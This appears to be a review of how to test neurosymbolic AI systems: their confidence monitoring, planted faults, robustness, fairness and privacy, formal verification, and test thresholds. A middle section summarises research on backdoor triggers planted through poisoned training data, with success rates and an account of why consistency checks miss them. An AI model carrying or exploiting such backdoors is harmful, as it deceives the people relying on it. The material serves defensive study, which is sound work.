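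*MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) tests how 35 models revise their views on 130 cases in areas such as medical diagnosis and code review. By design, 100 of the cases have no single right answer, so the benchmark cannot measure meta-d′. Each model analyses a case alone, revises its analysis after a self-review checklist, and revises it again after seeing eight other models' opinions. The separate revisions distinguish reconsideration from giving in to social pressure. In a trial, five models revised 96% of their claims after the checklist, compared with 37% after a general request to review.

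The published scores only weakly support the headline finding that larger models are better at evaluating reasoning but not at control, which includes adjusting their approach and resisting unjustified pressure. From GPT-4.1 Nano through Mini and GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, evaluation rose from 46 to 68, and control rose at every step, from 62 to 82. The two scores also moved together in the Gemma family. Language models scored both abilities, and a single general factor explained 80% of the differences between models.

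Cacioli's evidence for a gap between judging and acting also has another possible explanation. On a separate task, models could request a hint before answering. Sonnet 4.6 answered 98.6% of these questions without one, which Cacioli interprets as monitoring without regulation. But an answer with a hint earned only half credit, so answering directly was the better choice whenever Sonnet had more than a 50% chance of being right. Its average score was 0.91, so requesting a hint may rarely have been the better choice.

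### Moving the tests to a hybrid system

All these tests were run on language models, not on neurosymbolic systems. A language model usually gives both the answer and the confidence, but a neurosymbolic system may take its confidence from the extractor's probabilities, the inference layer's probability for the answer, or a separate error detector. A tester should measure the signal that triggers a retry, a handover or an abstention. Comparing it with the other signals on the same answers would show whether the system uses the best one.

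Servajean and Servajean note that the ratio can exceed 1 if new information arrives between the answer and the confidence rating. In a hybrid system, a Sudoku checker adds such information when it compares a network's digit readings with the rules. A ratio above 1 would then reflect the checker's contribution, not unusually good self-knowledge in the network.

Tests should cover concepts as well as answers, since confidence can be well calibrated for answers but badly for the concepts behind them. Yes-or-no concepts such as "pedestrian" also suit meta-d′ better than answers with many possible values. Testers need labelled images that show pedestrians and red lights separately, or a network that confuses the two may look competent. If a network has swapped two meanings, its d′ for those concepts is negative and the ratio meta-d′/d′ can't be usefully interpreted. The tester should then report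 how often the system is confidently wrong.

Tests of hybrid systems also need to control for cues in the input. A monitor that flags every foggy image may be useful, but it detects fog rather than the system's own errors. *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to build a fairer test. Its software searches for small changes to an input, such as redrawing a Sudoku digit, that make a hybrid system fail without changing the right answer. On four systems, including NASR, its best search strategy caused failures in 16% of attempts, compared with 6% for the best existing method designed for neural networks.

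Wen and colleagues looked for failures and did not test monitors. But a tester could take two altered versions of one puzzle, one that the system solves and one that it fails, and check whether the monitor is less confident about the one the system fails. Both versions would have the same puzzle and type of change, so the monitor could not succeed just by recognising hard puzzles or altered images.

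### Planting a known error

Naturally occurring errors rarely come with a label that identifies which component caused them. Fault injection avoids this problem by deliberately disturbing a chosen component or signal. *EAST* (2026), a proposal for testing robots in simulation, writes it as y′ = ω(y, θ), where y is the original signal, ω is the type of fault, θ is its settings and y′ is the altered signal. In a hybrid system, a tester could plant faults in three places and compare each with a harmless change:

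| Component | Planted fault | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Retrain the extractor with some red lights labelled "no light" | Retrain it on the same images with correct labels |
| Rules | Delete "stop for a pedestrian" | Rewrite the rule in an equivalent form |
| Translation | Change "months of service > 12" to "≤ 12" | Rename the variable |

The harmless changes test whether the monitor detects faults or merely reacts to any change. If it flags 70 of 100 faults and 10 of 100 harmless changes, its d′ for detecting faults is z(0.70) − z(0.10) = 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.80.

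For recognition, overwriting the extractor's output would be simpler than retraining the network, but the tester would have to choose a confidence for the false reading, and a low value would make the fault easy to detect while a high one could make it impossible. Retraining lets the network produce its own confidence in the mistake. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a similar approach, in which researchers planted eight faults in image classifiers through biased and sometimes mislabelled training data. Each fault affected only two classes and involved one feature that people could recognise, which made it easier to check whether a testing method had found it.

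The tester should also record whether each fault changes the answer. Deleting the pedestrian rule doesn't change the answer when the light is red, so a monitor that checks only answers can't detect the deletion in those images. For systems that compare several translations, the tester should put the same mistake into one translation in some trials and into all of them in others, because the comparison can expose the mistake only when it is in just one.

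Planted faults may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones, so a good result on them does not show how many real errors a monitor will catch. They are most useful for finding the kinds of fault a monitor misses. If it misses every deleted rule, for example, its developers know they need another way to check the rules.

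## Assessing trustworthiness across several dimensions

Good monitoring is only one part of trustworthiness. A driving system that detects when it is likely to be wrong may still miss some groups of pedestrians more often than others, or behave dangerously because someone tampered with its training data. In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel--Delétie and Sarker call a system trustworthy if people can rely on it for high-stakes decisions with little or no supervision. Besides good performance, this requires interpretability, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy.

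### Five properties and their tests

| Property | Meaning | Possible test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can understand how the system reaches its answers | Compare the concepts in its explanations with human labels | On the test data, the concepts mean what their names suggest | Whether users understand the explanations |
| Safety | The system avoids accidents and unintended harm | Simulate hazardous scenes and count harmful actions | It copes with these hazards | Hazards that nobody thought to include |
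| Robustness | It works on inputs unlike its training data, including manipulated ones | Add fog, blur or malicious changes and measure the accuracy lost | It withstands these changes | Other or larger changes |
| Fairness | It does not discriminate against particular groups | Compare error rates between groups | These groups face similar error rates | Smaller groups within them |
| Privacy | It does not reveal private training data | Try to work out from its outputs whether a given record was in the training data | This method of guessing fails | Attackers with other methods or more access |

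The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a longer list: trustworthy AI is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair with harmful bias managed. NIST discusses robustness mainly under reliability and puts deliberate attacks under security. This split is useful because a system that copes with fog may still be easy to attack.

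Accountability has no counterpart among the five properties. It depends partly on who answers for a system's mistakes, which cannot be determined by testing the software. NIST's framework is voluntary and sets no pass marks. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* that governance standards in general mostly check an organisation's processes and not whether a system's decisions are correct.

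### Which properties have researchers studied?

Michel--Delétie and Sarker searched eight leading conferences from 2021 and 2022, which had published more than 10,000 papers. All but two of the neurosymbolic papers they selected dealt with interpretability. Their method partly explains this imbalance. They left out papers mainly about robustness because robustness is hard to separate from performance, and four of the ten search terms they list for trustworthiness concern explanation or understanding, while fairness, privacy and safety have one each.

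*Responsible Reasoning*, a later review with no date limit, counted papers that described an implementation in enough detail to reproduce it. It found 11 on explainability, seven on robustness or safety, three on bias or fairness, two on interpretability or transparency and one on privacy. Including robustness may account for much of why this looks more balanced than the earlier review. Many of the papers used neurosymbolic methods to improve other AI systems, and few tested the neurosymbolic systems themselves.

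*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) tested robustness more directly by comparing neural networks with systems built in Scallop, a language that connects networks to logic rules. To save computation, Scallop considers only the *k* most probable ways of deriving each answer. In one task, the systems counted how many of five handwritten digits were a 3 or a 4. Both kinds of system were at least 97% accurate, but malicious changes to the images reduced the neural network's accuracy by 31% and that of the Scallop systems by only 7% to 9%.

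The Scallop systems did not have this advantage on every task. When the systems identified plants from photographs of leaves, the neural network lost 60% of its accuracy under attack, while the Scallop systems lost 68% to 79%. A system can also lose a smaller share of its accuracy and still be less accurate. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, one Scallop system lost 18.7% of its accuracy under ordinary corruption such as blur, and the neural network lost 19.6%. But the network started at 77% and the Scallop system at 71%, so the network was still more accurate on the corrupted images, at about 62% compared with about 58%.

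Richards and colleagues rate a system as more interpretable if it has readable intermediate results, so neurosymbolic systems meet this criterion by design. One of their experiments shows why testers should also inspect those results. In Pathfinder, a system decides whether a line connects two dots. The Scallop systems were as accurate as the neural network, at about 73%. Their concepts were wrong, but plotting them exposed a reasoning shortcut. The systems signalled their answer by switching a single dot on or off in the same part of every image. Malicious changes removed 97% to 99% of their accuracy, compared with 71% for the network.

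There is still much less evidence about fairness and privacy. Richards and colleagues measured fairness in one task, spoken-word recognition, and did not test privacy.

### How a hidden trigger gets past correct rules

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model through its training data. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears in an input, then gives an answer that serves the attacker. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether symbolic rules prevent this. The attacker in the study supplies some of the training examples, with triggers in the images and false labels, but cannot change the rules or the training procedure.

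They compared DeepProbLog with ordinary neural networks that had the same image encoder, training data and training settings. The neural networks had a learned final layer in place of DeepProbLog's logic program. There were four tasks:

- Addition: the system adds a handwritten digit to a known number from 0 to 9.
- Multiplication: it multiplies them instead.
- Clothing: it names the item in a picture, given a second, known item. The two must suit the same season and different parts of the body.
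- Driving: it extracts 21 concepts from a traffic scene and chooses among four actions.

The researchers used four kinds of trigger, from a visible patch to faint changes across the whole image, and repeated each experiment five times. The table shows how often the visible patch produced the answer the attacker wanted. The last column gives the highest success rate the rules allow.

| Task | Attacker's chosen answer | Neural network | DeepProbLog | Limit set by the rules |
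|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13 | 99.9% | 10.1% | 10.5% |
| Multiplication | 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 13 | 59.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Clothing | T-shirt | 99.4% | 58.8% | 60.5% |
| Driving | Stop | 97.9% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Driving | Go forward and stop at once | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |

Corallo and colleagues call this limit the reachability of an answer. If *z* is the concept that the trigger makes the network report and *c* is the known part of the input:

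reachability of an answer = highest share, over all *z*, of inputs whose *c* combines with *z* to give that answer

Suppose the attacker wants a sum of 13 and the trigger makes the network read every digit as 7. The program outputs 13 only when the known number is 6, which is the case for about a tenth of inputs. The attacker can easily force a product of 0, because anything multiplied by 0 is 0, but can't force a product of 13, because no two digits have that product.

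The protection in the addition task therefore came from a number that the attacker could not alter. The driving task has no such number, since all 21 concepts come from the same image. Its rules blocked the contradictory command to go forward and stop at the same time, but they gave little or no protection against any action they permit. One permitted action was to do nothing, which the patch caused 99% of the time even though it never occurred in the clean training data.

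A failed attack can still leave the system with a wrong answer. If the trigger makes a 3 look like a 7 and the known number is 2, the system answers 9 instead of 5, but the attack still fails if the attacker wanted 13. In separate runs, any wrong answer counted as a success. The patch then succeeded on 93% of additions with DeepProbLog and 98% with the neural network. With a trigger that slightly warps the image, DeepProbLog did worse, with an attack success rate of 86% against 56% for the neural network. DeepProbLog kept a clear advantage only on multiplication and clothing.

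In these runs, the attacker's labels shifted each answer to the next one. For an image of a 5 and the known number 8, the correct sum is 13. The compromised network can read the 5 as a 6, and the program then correctly calculates 6 + 8 = 14. A consistency check doesn't detect the error because every rule holds. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor either, because the compromised systems still got about 98% of clean additions right.

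Corallo and colleagues also examined the encoder's internal representations of the images. Triggered images formed a distinct group in DeepProbLog too, even when the attacker had altered few examples. The network had learned the trigger despite the rules, which only stopped it from turning the trigger into certain answers. The study covers a single neurosymbolic framework, and one of the four triggers failed on arithmetic against both kinds of system.

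### Are explicit rules trustworthy by design?

Many researchers present explicit rules as a source of trust. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) recommends neurosymbolic systems partly because people can understand their symbols and because rules can block hazardous actions. Guo and colleagues describe such systems as inherently auditable. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

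1. People can read the system's concepts and rules.
2. They can therefore check that the rules are right.
3. The symbolic part applies the rules without error, so no answer breaks them.
4. The system as a whole is therefore trustworthy.

The claim about error-free application is the strongest of these, and the contradictory driving command, with a success rate of 0%, is a good example. Readability is weaker support because a concept such as Pathfinder's dot can have a clear name but the wrong meaning. The rules are easier to check than a network's weights, but people can still overlook a missing rule.

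The conclusion would not follow even if the first three claims were true, because none of them is about whether the network reports the right concepts. Agiollo and Omicini make a similar objection in *Measuring Trustworthiness in Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2023). They accept that symbolic parts are mostly stable and verifiable, but argue that nobody can tell in advance how the neural part will affect the whole. Testers should therefore measure the coupling of the two. For example, they could add errors to the rules, or rewrite them in an equivalent form, and see whether the combined system changes. Marra and colleagues likewise name agreement in meaning between the neural and symbolic parts as one of the field's two major challenges.

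Parmar (2026), as summarised by Corallo and colleagues, objects that attackers can target every layer: perception, knowledge, reasoning, data and the software that coordinates them. The backdoor study confirms this for data and perception. But purely neural systems also have those two layers, and DeepProbLog was harder to attack on average. Parmar's objection shows that rules don't automatically make a system safe, but they could still make it safer.

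It is best to make narrower claims about trustworthiness and support them with stronger proof. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez et al., 2026) treats assurance as a matter of degree. Networks trained without any requirements provide the weakest assurance. Systems that use rules as penalties in training or give forbidden outputs a probability of zero provide more, and systems with the requirements built into their design provide the most. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematics, writes proofs in the formal language Lean, which checks every step. Its guarantee is strong because a formally stated problem involves no perception. A system with a camera needs a proof that also covers its neural network.

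### Proving robustness for the whole pipeline

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) checks the networks and the rules together. It turns the rules into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications and attaches it to the networks' outputs, so existing software for verifying neural networks can handle the whole pipeline. The software assumes every pixel may change by up to a small amount, ε, and calculates the range of values each step could produce, through to the final probability.

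In their driving example, one network detects red lights and cars in front, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. The car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. The probability that the chosen action fits the detected concepts is:

p = brake + accelerate × (1 − red light) × (1 − car in front)

Suppose the permitted pixel changes could move the probability of braking between 0.6 and 0.9, accelerating between 0.1 and 0.4, a red light between 0.3 and 0.4, and a car in front between 0.1 and 0.2. The lowest possible result is 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.648, which is above 0.5, so the software certifies the image as robust.

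The calculation can underestimate the minimum because it sets braking and accelerating to their lowest values together, which is impossible because the two must add up to 1. The true minimum is 0.792. If the lower limit for braking were 0.4, the calculated minimum would be 0.448 and the image would fail, although the true minimum would be 0.688. An image can therefore fail without being vulnerable. Exact answers are much harder to compute because the software may have to try every combination of upper and lower limits, and the number of combinations doubles with each added concept.

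On handwritten digits with an ε of 0.001, the method certified 90.6% of two-digit sums and 76.7% of five-digit sums. Exact calculation in the symbolic part raised the second figure only to 78.3%, so the shortcut lost little. These are the results on real dashcam images:

| Largest change per pixel (ε) | Images certified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

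If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, the largest of these changes is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. The guarantee therefore covers only changes too small for such an image to record, not fog or a visible trigger. Manginas and colleagues expect better results from networks trained to be easy to verify.

The certified property is also weaker than safe driving. If one network misses a red light and the other accelerates, the action fits the detected concepts, so the image can pass. The method answers part of Agiollo and Omicini's objection because it tests the coupled system in about 0.09 seconds per image, but it cannot establish that the concepts are correct.

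### Two failures behind one average

Agiollo and Omicini recommend many specialised measures, each for a single issue, which an evaluator can then weight and combine into one score. The specialised measures are useful, but combining them hides which test a system failed. Consider two hypothetical driving systems:

| Test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts identified correctly | 98% | 95% |
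| Correct actions that stay correct in fog | 60% | 97% |
| Pedestrians in wheelchairs detected | 97% | 62% |
| Simulated hazards handled safely | 97% | 98% |
| Average | 88% | 88% |

System A is dangerous in fog and system B is dangerous to people in wheelchairs. Both would pass a rule that requires an average above 85%, but fail one that requires at least 90% on every test. The average also doesn't help in choosing a remedy. Keeping system A off the road in fog might be enough, but no such restriction would make system B acceptable.

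A combined score also depends on how the evaluator converts each measurement into points. Richards and colleagues' results on spoken words show how much this can matter. The neural network was 86% accurate and the fairest Scallop system was 87% accurate. When the sound was maliciously altered, the network lost 66.4% of its accuracy and the Scallop system lost 83.4%. But the difference in accuracy between well-represented and under-represented groups of speakers was 6.5 percentage points for the network and 2.6 for the Scallop system.

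Suppose an evaluator subtracts each figure from 100% and averages the two results. The network scores 64% and the Scallop system 57%. Another evaluator scores fairness on a scale from 0% for a gap of 10 percentage points between groups to 100% for no gap. The fairness scores become 35% and 74%, and the averages become 34% and 45%, which reverses the ranking.

### A test plan with separate thresholds

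A plan for the driving system could set a threshold for each property before testing begins and require the system to meet every threshold. The figures below are only examples, because acceptable risk depends on where and how people will use the car.

| Property | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Compare concepts with human labels, including scenes with only a pedestrian or only a red light | At least 98% correct for every concept that can stop the car |
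| Safety | Simulate 3,000 varied hazards, including some that the rules omit, such as fallen trees | No collisions that a careful driver would avoid |
| Robustness | Repeat the same scenes in fog, rain and glare, and with malicious changes | At most 2 percentage points fewer correct actions in any condition |
| Fairness | Compare the share of pedestrians missed by age, skin colour and use of a wheelchair | At most 1 percentage point between any two groups |
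| Privacy | Guess whether images were in the training data, using equal numbers that were and were not | At most 52% of guesses correct |

The fairness test needs a large sample. If the system misses about 2% of pedestrians, the tester needs roughly 1,500 pedestrians from each group to measure the difference in miss rates with a margin of error of one percentage point. None of these five tests measures how well the car's error monitor detects the system's own errors, so the monitor needs a separate test.

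Developers should repeat the whole plan after every change, because fixing one fault can cause another. They can also use the rules to list the dangerous actions that a corrupted image could produce. Measuring reachability requires only the rules and an estimate of how often each trusted input occurs, without any training or attack.

Testing cannot show that very rare failures are rare enough. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3 ÷ *n*. Passing all 3,000 simulated hazards can therefore show only that the system fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 similar hazards. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) puts the standard for safety-critical systems at around one failure in 100 million hours of operation, and says that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee it. Testing whether a system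 meets that standard would take about 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need 34 years, and any change to the software could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

Simulation is faster, but its results apply to real roads only if the simulator reproduces the rare events that cause failures. Conformal guarantees average over all cases, so they do not ensure reliability in the rare ones. Backdoors are even harder to find by sampling, because the trigger may never appear in ordinary driving. Corallo and colleagues suggest giving the rules trusted information that an attacker cannot alter. In a car, this information might come from a radar that can trigger braking even when the camera's concepts lead to "go".
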